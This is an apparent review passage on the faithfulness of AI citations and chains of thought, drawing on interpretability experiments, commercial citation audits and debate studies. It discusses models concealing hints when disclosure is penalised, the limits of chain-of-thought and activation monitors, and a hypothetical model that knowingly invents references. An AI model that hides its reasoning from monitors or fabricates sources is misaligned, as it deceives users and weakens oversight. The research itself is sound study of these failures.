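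Experimenters could learn more about intent by changing the model's incentives. If a model omits a hint equally often whether or not disclosure is penalised, habit or inability is the simpler explanation. If it discloses the hint freely at first, but reaches the same answer without mentioning it once it has information that an overseer will penalise disclosure, concealment becomes much more likely. Dhoot and colleagues gave their models no reason to hide anything, so we cannot tell from their rates whether the models would conceal a hint if they had a reason to.

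## Measurements inside the model

Editing a document shows whether a model follows the document or its memory when the two conflict, but not where its answer came from when they match. Van Dort and Heuss therefore argue that researchers cannot tell whether a citation is faithful from inputs and outputs alone, and have to examine the computation between them.

A model computes its outputs through activations, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token at each layer. If the model's weights are public, researchers can record its activations, compare them between runs and replace them.

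### Patching the decision to cite

In their study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, van Dort and Heuss used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to find out which ones matter:

1. Give the model a document that answers the question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and ask for the capital of Uganda. The instructions tell the model to cite the document if it is relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.
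2. Ask the same question with an irrelevant document of the same form and length, for example about the capital of another country.
3. Repeat one of these runs, but replace a chosen activation with its counterpart from the other run.
4. Measure how much the replacement changes the model's preference for starting a citation.

The preference, L, is the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop. The effect of a patch is then

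score = (L_patched − L_irrelevant) / (L_relevant − L_irrelevant)

Suppose L is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises L from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, so the patched activation has restored half of the difference. Patching in the other direction shows which activations the model needs in order to cite.

The decision to cite began with a match between names. An early layer added information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model passed this information on to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activation at that one word between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Corrupting one could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring one usually recovered only 10% to 30%, which suggests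 that several conditions had to hold at once.

The model's representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the main influences on its decision to cite. It should have been a strong influence if the citation reflected where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the citation may come from a heuristic separate from the process that produces the answer.

The evidence that citing and answering are separate processes is incomplete. A model that used the document would also have to identify it as being about Uganda, so matching names is compatible with faithful citation. The irrelevant documents lacked both the name and the answer, so the comparison can't show whether the model would cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The answer token was also relevant, since signals from earlier layers converged there before the model decided. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge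 that they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the processes for answering and citing may overlap.

The researchers then tested whether strengthening or weakening the components they had found could control citations. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of a stricter selection of components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 87%. On the full set of questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. The components seem to control how readily the model cites. A restored citation is correct because the document contains the answer. But the model usually gave the same answer without the intervention,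 so restoring the citation does not show that the model had started to use the document.

Intervening on the components raised the share of correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4% on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite every document it needed and no others. With a stronger intervention, the number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is still under 2%. Some citations failed only because of their format, such as "from Document 1". The patching itself covered one small model, one document at a time and a single sentence template, so larger models trained to cite may work differently.

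### Tracing words to passages

Patching explains how a model decides to cite, but a reader wants to know which source influenced a particular sentence. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) proposes MIRAGE, a method that replaces the model's own citations with ones calculated from its internals.

MIRAGE first finds the words that depend on the context, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. It keeps the words for which the difference is unusually large within that answer. For each of these, it finds the word y* that the model would have preferred without the passages, and calculates how strongly each context token j favours the word it actually wrote, y:

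influence of token j = ‖∇_j (p(y) − p(y*))‖

The gradient ∇_j describes how the gap between the two probabilities would change if the vector for token j changed slightly. The citations for the sentence are then the documents that contain the most influential tokens, for example the top 5%.

Qi and colleagues had two models with 7 billion parameters answer open-ended questions with citations. They removed the citations and let MIRAGE assign new ones to the same text. An entailment checker judged both sets:

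| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model | 41.4% | 24.3% |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 | The model | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2% | 29.1% |

Neither model had special training in citing sources, and they had left 55% to 62% of their sentences without a citation, so part of the gain in recall comes from a low starting point. The checker also measures support, so the table shows that MIRAGE often finds better citations but not that they are more faithful. The same applies to a test on short answers in five languages. Without any tuning, MIRAGE agreed 83% of the time with human annotators, who had judged whether a document supported the answer.

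Two answers about library alarms illustrate the difference. In one, Zephyr closely followed document 1's account of how librarians "desensitize" a book at checkout, but did not cite it. MIRAGE traced the sentence to document 1. In the other, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad could prevent false alarms, and cited document 3, which was about security systems and explained how to stop a siren with a code. MIRAGE assigned no source. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because stopping an alarm is not the same as preventing one. Their reason shows that document 3 did not support the sentence, but not that the model ignored the document. An answer about library books would be unlikely to mention a keypad unless document 3 had influenced it, so the model's citation was probably faithful.

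MIRAGE, like other methods that compare a model with and without its passages, can miss the source of a fact that the model also has in memory. Conversely, some words will usually pass the cutoff even when the model writes an answer mostly from memory, because the cutoff is relative to the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues warn that MIRAGE may give redundant citations when several documents repeat a fact.

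### Probes before the reasoning starts

To study chains of thought, researchers usually use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something about a model from its activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag marking the correct choice.

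The researchers asked every question without a hint and then with hints towards each option in turn. They called an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept a different answer, and "aligned" if it had already chosen the hinted option without the hint. They used a keyword search to exclude chains of thought that mentioned the hint. In the remaining cases, motivated and aligned answers can look the same, because both chains argue for the hinted option without acknowledging the hint.

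One probe used the model's activations from before it had written any reasoning to predict whether the hint would change the model's answer. It did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read all of the reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. A more capable monitor might have narrowed the gap, but it could not have used information missing from the text.

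The early probe may have detected uncertainty about the question, since a model is easier to sway when it is unsure. Its success therefore does not prove that the model had already chosen its answer. Other studies test more directly whether models settle on an answer early. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the last token before the reasoning and concluded that models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* examined two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found cases in which they had internally settled on an answer but kept reasoning without revealing it. Using a probe to decide when to stop cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU exam questions and by 30% on harder science questions, with similar accuracy. The smaller reduction on hard questions fits the earlier finding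 that models depend more on written reasoning when a task is difficult.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify the option that the hint favoured. Its accuracy was high at the start of the chain, near chance in the middle and high again at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint could still have been available to the model in the middle of the chain, though, because the probe reads the activations at only one position and the model can draw on earlier ones. At the end of the chain, the probe identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time for two of the models, and accuracy was high even when the model had rejected the hint.

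### Reading a chain through another model

A probe usually gives a score without an explanation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a method that tries to describe in words how faithful chains of thought differ from unfaithful ones. It uses the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes a model more likely to produce.

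Wang and colleagues took pairs of chains that answered the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They averaged the differences between the paired chains' activations at each layer and in each fifth of the chain, then used the lens to find the words that best matched the faithful side, including "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, VERITAS measures where the activations match such words, which words they match and how the matches change as the reasoning proceeds. A simple classifier combines these measurements.

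The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, with Qwen3-4B supplying the activations. Chance is 50%.

| Dataset | VERITAS | Ordinary probe on the last token | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hinted questions) | 85% | 82% | 58% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77% | 73% | 67% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 72% | 56% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 77% | 56% | 57% |
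| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 64% | 52% | 44% |

VERITAS did best throughout, but its activations mostly came from a model other than the one that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's activations. Qwen3-4B's activations can't contain anything about GPT-4o-mini's computation that is not in the text. When the two models differ, VERITAS is judging the chain of thought from its text alone, so its success doesn't show that the original model's activations reveal unfaithfulness.

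The labels also favour methods that read the text well. A BonaFide chain counts as faithful if its text acknowledges relying on the hint, and people labelled the other four datasets by reading the chains. The language model used as a judge had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might come closer to matching VERITAS.

The results transfer only partly between datasets. When Wang and colleagues trained VERITAS on one of the four human-labelled datasets and tested it on another, it kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy. But with Qwen3-4B, average accuracy fell from 72% to about 64%, which removed about a third of VERITAS's advantage over guessing. The lens also adds noise. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions corrupt the average the lens relies on, and they released a version that filters out poor readings.

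### Represented or used

A model can represent information without using it, as the probe that recovered rejected hints suggests. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested this on a benchmark of 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. In one unsolvable variant, the task was to count the licence plates with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B calculated 1,170, although a probe of its activations classified the problem as unsolvable.

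They then used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. If the model relied on what the probe had found, pushing its activations towards "unsolvable" should have made it decline more problems. This happened in two Qwen models. In Llama and the much larger Gemma-4-31B, steering shifted the activations as intended but had no detectable effect, at any strength, on how often the models declined. The experiment shows that a successful probe can find a direction that makes no difference to the output. It doesn't prove that Llama and Gemma don't use the information, because they may use it in a form that the probe missed.

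Steering can also affect too much of a model's behavior. Strong steering made the smaller Qwen model decline roughly 60% to 80% of solvable problems, compared with 1% normally. Xiros and colleagues had to restrict steering to tokens where the probe already indicated an unsolvable problem. An intervention is therefore more informative if researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce.

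*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had only been associated with the question, there would have been no reason to expect that answer. In a comparable test for citations, researchers would change the model's internal record of a fact's source and predict which document it would cite next. Such tests take considerable work for each prompt, and the Anthropic researchers found the features using a substitute network trained to imitate the original model.

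### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders could produce explanations with much less work. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. In three Claude models, the descriptions preserved about 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

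Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward favours descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they explain what it does. They imagine a state described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to identify the state, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording did not interfere with the reconstruction. Similarly, a tool might describe the state behind "Berlin" as "recalling Germany's capital from document 1". The words "Germany's capital" could provide most of the information needed to reconstruct the state, and the part about document 1, which matters for faithfulness, could be wrong.

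The arrangement resembles the joint training that produced one-pixel explanations of handwritten digits. The verbaliser selects what to show, the reconstructor learns to interpret it, and the reward does not require that a person can understand the message. Anthropic's researchers start the training from ordinary summaries and penalise departures from that style, which keeps the descriptions readable but does not ensure that they are true. Removing a true claim about the input from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the effect was noisy. The rate of invented details did not fall during training. The researchers did not run this removal test on claims about the model's own reasoning.

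The descriptions can still lead to discoveries. Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and converted the edit back into a change in activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Both findings depend on a check outside the description. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are hardest to find for hidden aims, where the tools would be most useful.

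Anthropic is interested in reading activations partly because it is concerned that written reasoning will become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. If such a monitor relies on descriptions whose individual statements may be false, a suspicious description can prompt an investigation with other methods, but a description with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

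## Audits of citations in systems people use

Most companies that sell AI search and research tools publish neither their models' weights nor records of what the models read. An outside auditor usually has only the question, the answer and the cited pages. The auditor can use these to check whether each source exists, supports the statement and is a suitable kind of source for the question, and whether the sources together represent the available evidence. The auditor can't tell from them where the model got its answer, so estimates of how often models answer from memory come from laboratory tests such as value substitution.

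### Two audits of support

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge the citations of four early AI search engines. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Across the four systems, recall averaged 51.5% and precision averaged 74.5%. Bing Chat had a recall of 58.7% and a precision of 89.5%, while YouChat had 11.1% and 63.6%.

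Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, ran a much larger audit in March and April of that year. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities where answers require expertise, affect real decisions and matter to companies with something to sell. They put the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, without specifying what kind of sources to cite or how many. The models wrote 112,000 answers containing about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to evaluate.

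GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, classified the questions, pages and citations. Each citation received a score from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

- **Fidelity** is whether the page contains what the sentence claims. 30.6% of citations failed.
- **Suitability** is whether this type of source is credible on this subject. A fixed table gives forums a 5 for programming and a 1 for medicine. 27.1% failed.
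- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose fits the question. An advertisement is a poor fit for a factual question. 5.1% failed.

For each kind of classification, three people labelled 200 examples, and the model agreed with the majority in 83% to 91% of them.

### What the failure rates count

Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6% as citations that distort their sources, but most of them cite a page for something it does not contain:

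| Judge's verdict on the cited sentence | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | 61.2% | No |
| It overstates the source | 7.1% | No |
| The source contradicts it | 1.1% | No |
| It takes a point from the source out of context | 6.1% | Yes |
| The claim is absent from the source | 24.5% | Yes |

Oddly, the scale ranks a contradiction as less serious than a missing claim. If every citation without full support counted as a failure, the rate would be 38.8%.

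Some of the failures are debatable, though. GPT-5 was asked in what sense 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. It answered that if only death counts as significant, about 99.4% did not die, and it cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues present this as a fabricated claim because the figure does not appear on the page. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so a reader can calculate the 99.4% survival rate from it, and the model may well have done the same.

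In another case, xAI's Grok correctly gave the number of layers in an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that did not mention it. The model must have got the number from memory or from another page. This is the most an outside audit can detect about where a claim came from. If the cited page lacks the claim, the model probably got it elsewhere, but the audit cannot identify the source.

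The rate of suitability failures was 38.3% for sources on medicine, law and finance, where they could do the most harm, and 21.1% for sources on other subjects. When a user asked why they should avoid exercise after donating blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog and repeated its warning about dizziness and bruising almost word for word. The citation got the highest score for fidelity and the lowest for suitability. The suitability score reflects only the type of page, so it doesn't show that the blog's advice was wrong.

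Seo and colleagues could not retrieve the pages for 36.8% of the citations. Many of these pages were blogs and forums, so the researchers call their reported failure rates lower bounds. But they also note that the missing PDFs were mostly research papers and official documents, and leaving these out would raise the measured suitability failure rate. For most models, between 2% and 5% of citations led to an unreachable address, but for Google's two models, more than 14% did. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had closed months earlier.

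*Verified Misguidance* also reports that 96.1% of answers from one version of Grok had at least one citation that failed on at least one dimension. The lowest rate was 71.3%, for Claude Haiku. The paper describes the Grok result as up to 96% of users encountering at least one misleading citation, but the figure is a share of answers, not users. These rates are high partly because answers contain many citations. Claude Sonnet had about 12.7 usable citations per answer, so although 13.1% of its citations failed on fidelity, 62.9% of its answers included at least one such failure. A single failure may also be trivial, since citing a company's page for a minor medical point counts as much as inventing a dose.

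### Who selects the sources

No provider did well on both of the main dimensions:

| Provider | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

Models can give the same answer but differ in how often their citations pass the fidelity test. All ten models agreed that ordinary fish oil contains very little vitamin A. All six of Anthropic's citations for this claim passed, while six of Google's seven failed.

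Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variance in ten models' average citation quality scores to the provider. They suggest that the search system, which a provider's models share, matters more than the model. Among individual citations, however, their published figures imply that the provider accounts for only about 7% of the variation in fidelity, 4% in suitability and less than 1% in alignment. A reader who knows which company made a tool therefore learns little about whether a particular citation is sound.

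Even the differences between companies may come from their models rather than from search. A provider usually trains its models and runs their search system, so comparing providers can't separate the two effects. Comparisons within a provider suggest that the model matters too. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini share a search system, but their suitability failure rates were 8.0% and 14.3%. The larger model may have written better search queries or chosen better pages from the results. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity about half as often as its ordinary model (18.0% against 34.1%), while their suitability rates were almost the same.

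Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation. They propose giving different models the same retrieved pages, which would show how much of the selection each model does. Commercial search systems are closed, so outsiders can't currently run this experiment on them. Auditors therefore have to treat the search system and the model as a single system that selects the citations.

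### Evidence that never reaches the reader

An answer can pass every check on its individual citations and still mislead by leaving something out. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether antibiotics cause colon cancer. The system's answer begins with "yes" and explains that taking them can slightly increase the risk. Studies have found an association, but the answer does not mention that they have not shown that antibiotics cause the cancer.

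In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for one-sided answers from AI search engines and deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They asked 168 questions on contested subjects, often worded to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. In August 2025, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's research mode were one-sided, compared with 63.1% for both YouChat and Perplexity, 80.1% for Gemini and 94.8% for Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode.

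The test is lenient, because a long report counts as balanced if it contains a single sentence of dissent. GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, agreeing with the user each time. Unravelling can't correct for this kind of slant, because it depends on every sender pushing in the same direction.

In the same audit, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The language model that judged support agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62), so these figures are uncertain. The study gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% and 40.3%.

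If an agent's answer includes no opposing statements, an auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether the agent failed to find counter-evidence or found it and left it out. The auditor also needs to know what the agent could have read and what it did read. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents' selection of evidence often can't be audited afterwards, and proposes that agents link each important claim to its evidence in a form that preserves contradictions.

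### Measuring what an agent left unread

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, solved this problem in the laboratory by fixing the documents in advance. They replaced a publicly available research agent's web search with a closed collection of documents for each of 36 questions. Each document had a score between −1 and 1 for how strongly it opposed or supported a claim. The researchers compared the average score of the whole collection with that of the documents the agent read. They ran each search twice, ranking supporting documents first and then opposing documents first.

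After two documents, the average of what the agent had read was off by 0.57. Reversing the ranking changed that average by 0.58, although the available evidence was the same. In 49% of cases, the documents read pointed to a different conclusion (for, against or neutral) from the full collection. The early documents also influenced the later search, and by the fourth round the agent was writing different queries in 64% of the paired runs. Two documents would often be unrepresentative even if the agent chose them at random, so the effect of the ranking is better evidence of a biased search than the size of the error.

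Xiao and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the average of the full collection from a biased search:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × sum over documents read of (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

Here Y is the score of a document the agent read, m is a prediction of that score made before the search, and m̄ is the average prediction for all N documents. K is the maximum number of rounds, p is the probability that the agent would choose the document, and s is the probability that the search would last that long. Dividing by p gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose, because they represent similar ones it did not choose.

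Suppose again that three studies favour a claim and seven go against it, scored +1 and −1, so the true average is −0.4. An agent reads one study and picks a favourable one 90% of the time, so the average score it finds is +0.8. Each favourable study has a 0.3 probability of being picked, so its weight is 1/(10 × 0.3), or one-third. Each unfavourable study has a probability of 1/70, so its weight is 7. If every prediction is zero, the corrected estimate averages 0.9 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 7 = −0.4, which matches the true average. But any single search gives either +0.33 or −7, which is useless. Xiao and colleagues therefore pull the estimate towards the predictions and keep it between −1 and 1.

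With this adjustment, the error for the public agent fell from 0.57 to 0.23. However, the predictions alone, which use nothing the agent read, had an error of 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the full collection and knowing roughly what was in it. Someone auditing a commercial research agent has neither such a collection, since the agent searches the open web, nor a record of the probabilities.

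### Citations that lose their criticism

Papers written by people offer another standard of comparison, because their authors have already decided how to present their sources. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences and removed sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works cited. Each model had to write a replacement sentence and suggest real papers to cite. Another model then classified the original and the replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

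In the original papers, 19% of citation sentences were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of those the models wrote. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models' replacement was also contrasting only 34.6% to 50.6% of the time. Between 12.5% and 31.1% of contrasting sentences became supporting, while 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences became contrasting.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the removed sentence may have contained the only sign of disagreement. A neutral sentence is a sensible guess for a model that is unsure, since 60% of the originals were neutral. But guessing neutral would also reduce the number of supporting sentences, and five of the six models wrote more of these than the human authors did. Supporting sentences made up 41% of GPT-5.1's output, compared with 21% in the original papers. Its tone hardly changed when the researchers gave it live web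 search, so lack of access to critical papers is unlikely to be the main cause.

The classifications are somewhat uncertain. The paper reports that the judge agreed moderately well with three human annotators, but its limitations section says that nobody validated the labels against human judgment. A second judge model found even fewer contrasting citations. The task also differs from ordinary research, because the models had to fill a gap in someone else's argument. The results are most relevant to authors who use a model to draft a literature review, which may then show more agreement in a field than there is.

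### Real sources for the wrong drug or the wrong rule

Checks of whether a source supports an answer can fail when the source is about something slightly different from what was asked. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes medical systems that are asked about one drug and present another drug's clinical evidence as if it applied. The document is real and contains the reported result, so the answer can pass tests for invented facts, unfaithfulness to the documents and fake citations.

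In tests designed to provoke misattribution, 13 models misattributed evidence at rates of 8% to 87% under the hardest conditions. Specialised medical models were among the worst. In a system already in use, the rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs, and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped misattributing evidence but made up claims instead. The documents evidently affected which error the models made, but the models gave unsupported answers either way.

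The remedy, checking whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question, caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were errors. Despite the name *Deceptive Grounding*, these error rates do not show that the models knew they had the wrong drug.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI legal research tools on over 200 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. The three tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

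LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link to a real case could satisfy a narrow reading of this promise even if the case did not support the answer. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The case did set that standard, so checking the citation against its text would not have revealed the error.

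*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. The tracker covers only known matters, so it cannot give an error rate, but it shows that checking only whether a cited authority exists would miss many of the problems that reach court.

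Demir also tested what models do when the correct answer is missing. The models read an excerpt from a court opinion and had to choose which of five holdings (legal conclusions) the court had attributed to a cited case, or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six generative language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also rejected all five holdings in 26% of the questions that did have a correct one, while the generative models did so in fewer than 8%.

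Demir used inexpensive models with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. But the experiment reproduces a common situation, in which a search fails to find the right source and the model must either cite the closest one or report that it has none. A test that always includes the right source would not reveal this weakness. On the original questions, the best generative model was 88% accurate.

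### When a model knows that a reference is false

These error rates don't measure deception, because a wrong citation can come from a misreading or a deliberate choice. *Clinical LLM Deception Raises Safety Governance Concerns* describes an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* that draws a similar distinction. The article treats hallucination as unintended fabrication caused by gaps in knowledge, and deception as a model misrepresenting its reasoning or capabilities to make its output seem more credible.

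The model's reasoning and its record of actions would be better evidence of deception. Suppose a user asks for three studies, and the model writes in its reasoning that it cannot look any up and will supply plausible titles. If it then presents the titles as real, the reasoning shows that it had represented the problem and withheld it from the user. One such case is stronger evidence of deception than thousands of wrong citations without the reasoning behind them. It still doesn't meet Shi and colleagues' definition of strategic deception, which also requires that the false belief serve an objective.

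Developers are best placed to find such cases because they can have another model search the reasoning from many conversations. They can also compare the citations with the pages the model opened. A citation to an unopened page is weaker evidence, because the search results may have included an extract that supported the claim.

The rate of such cases would depend heavily on which conversations the developer counted. If one conversation in 100 asks for references and the model knowingly invents them in a tenth of those, the rate is 0.1% of all conversations but 10% of those that ask for references. Either figure would probably be too low, because models often leave things out of their written reasoning, as the hint experiments showed.

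## Experiments with readers shown selected evidence

Experiments can measure what readers come to believe from selected evidence, because the researchers know the right answer and what the selector left out. Audits can count one-sided or unsuitable citations, but they do not measure readers' beliefs. Most of the experiments use reading tests in which the selector sees a whole text and the reader sees only the parts the selector picks.

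### One true sentence

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built programs called evidence agents solely to select persuasive evidence. They took multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students and assigned an agent to each possible answer. Each agent could not write its own text, but picked the sentence from the exam passage that it predicted would make a question-answering model most confident in the agent's answer, right or wrong. For one passage, a conversation about how life might change in the next 50 years, three agents picked sentences that made the model over 99% sure of three different answers.

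People then answered 100 questions from the RACE collection, which has four options per question. They saw either no text or one sentence that supported a particular option:

| What people saw | Chose the supported answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence picked by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

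One genuine sentence roughly doubled the rate at which people chose a particular wrong answer, though right answers were still much easier to support. The agent that selected evidence had learned to convince a model, but it persuaded people about as well as a human selector did.

The researchers also had the agents compete, so that people saw sentences chosen to support each answer, about a fifth of the passage in total. Accuracy was 73.2% with the best agents, compared with 82.3% for the full passage and 52.5% for no text. People did about as well (73.5%) with a similar amount of text that a human had picked without favouring any answer, so competition between biased selectors did not improve on neutral selection for these questions.

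### Adding arguments

A chatbot usually explains its evidence as well as showing it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Each argument came with one to three extracts. The 194 people who judged the answers had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

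The extracts improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not. For about half of the questions, both hurried readers and people who had read the whole text had found the wrong option tempting. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. When people saw arguments, each additional extract for an answer made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. Of the 91 people who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, but distrust was unrelated to accuracy.

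*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding counter-arguments, with their own extracts, would help judges. The 16 judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

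One question from the experiment asks what an alien ship's main concern is. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine tells a passenger that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. One writer used it to argue that the ship wants to deliver the humans unharmed to its masters, and the other used it to argue that the masters must be bounty hunters. The reply to the second argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is decisive but can't be proved with any extract.

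### An opponent who can show the rest

These judges could search the story themselves. Readers who can't may have more need of an opponent who knows the same material and can show them what a one-sided selection omits. This is part of the case for AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

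Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea mainly with people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges never saw the story, only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and 21 human judges. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

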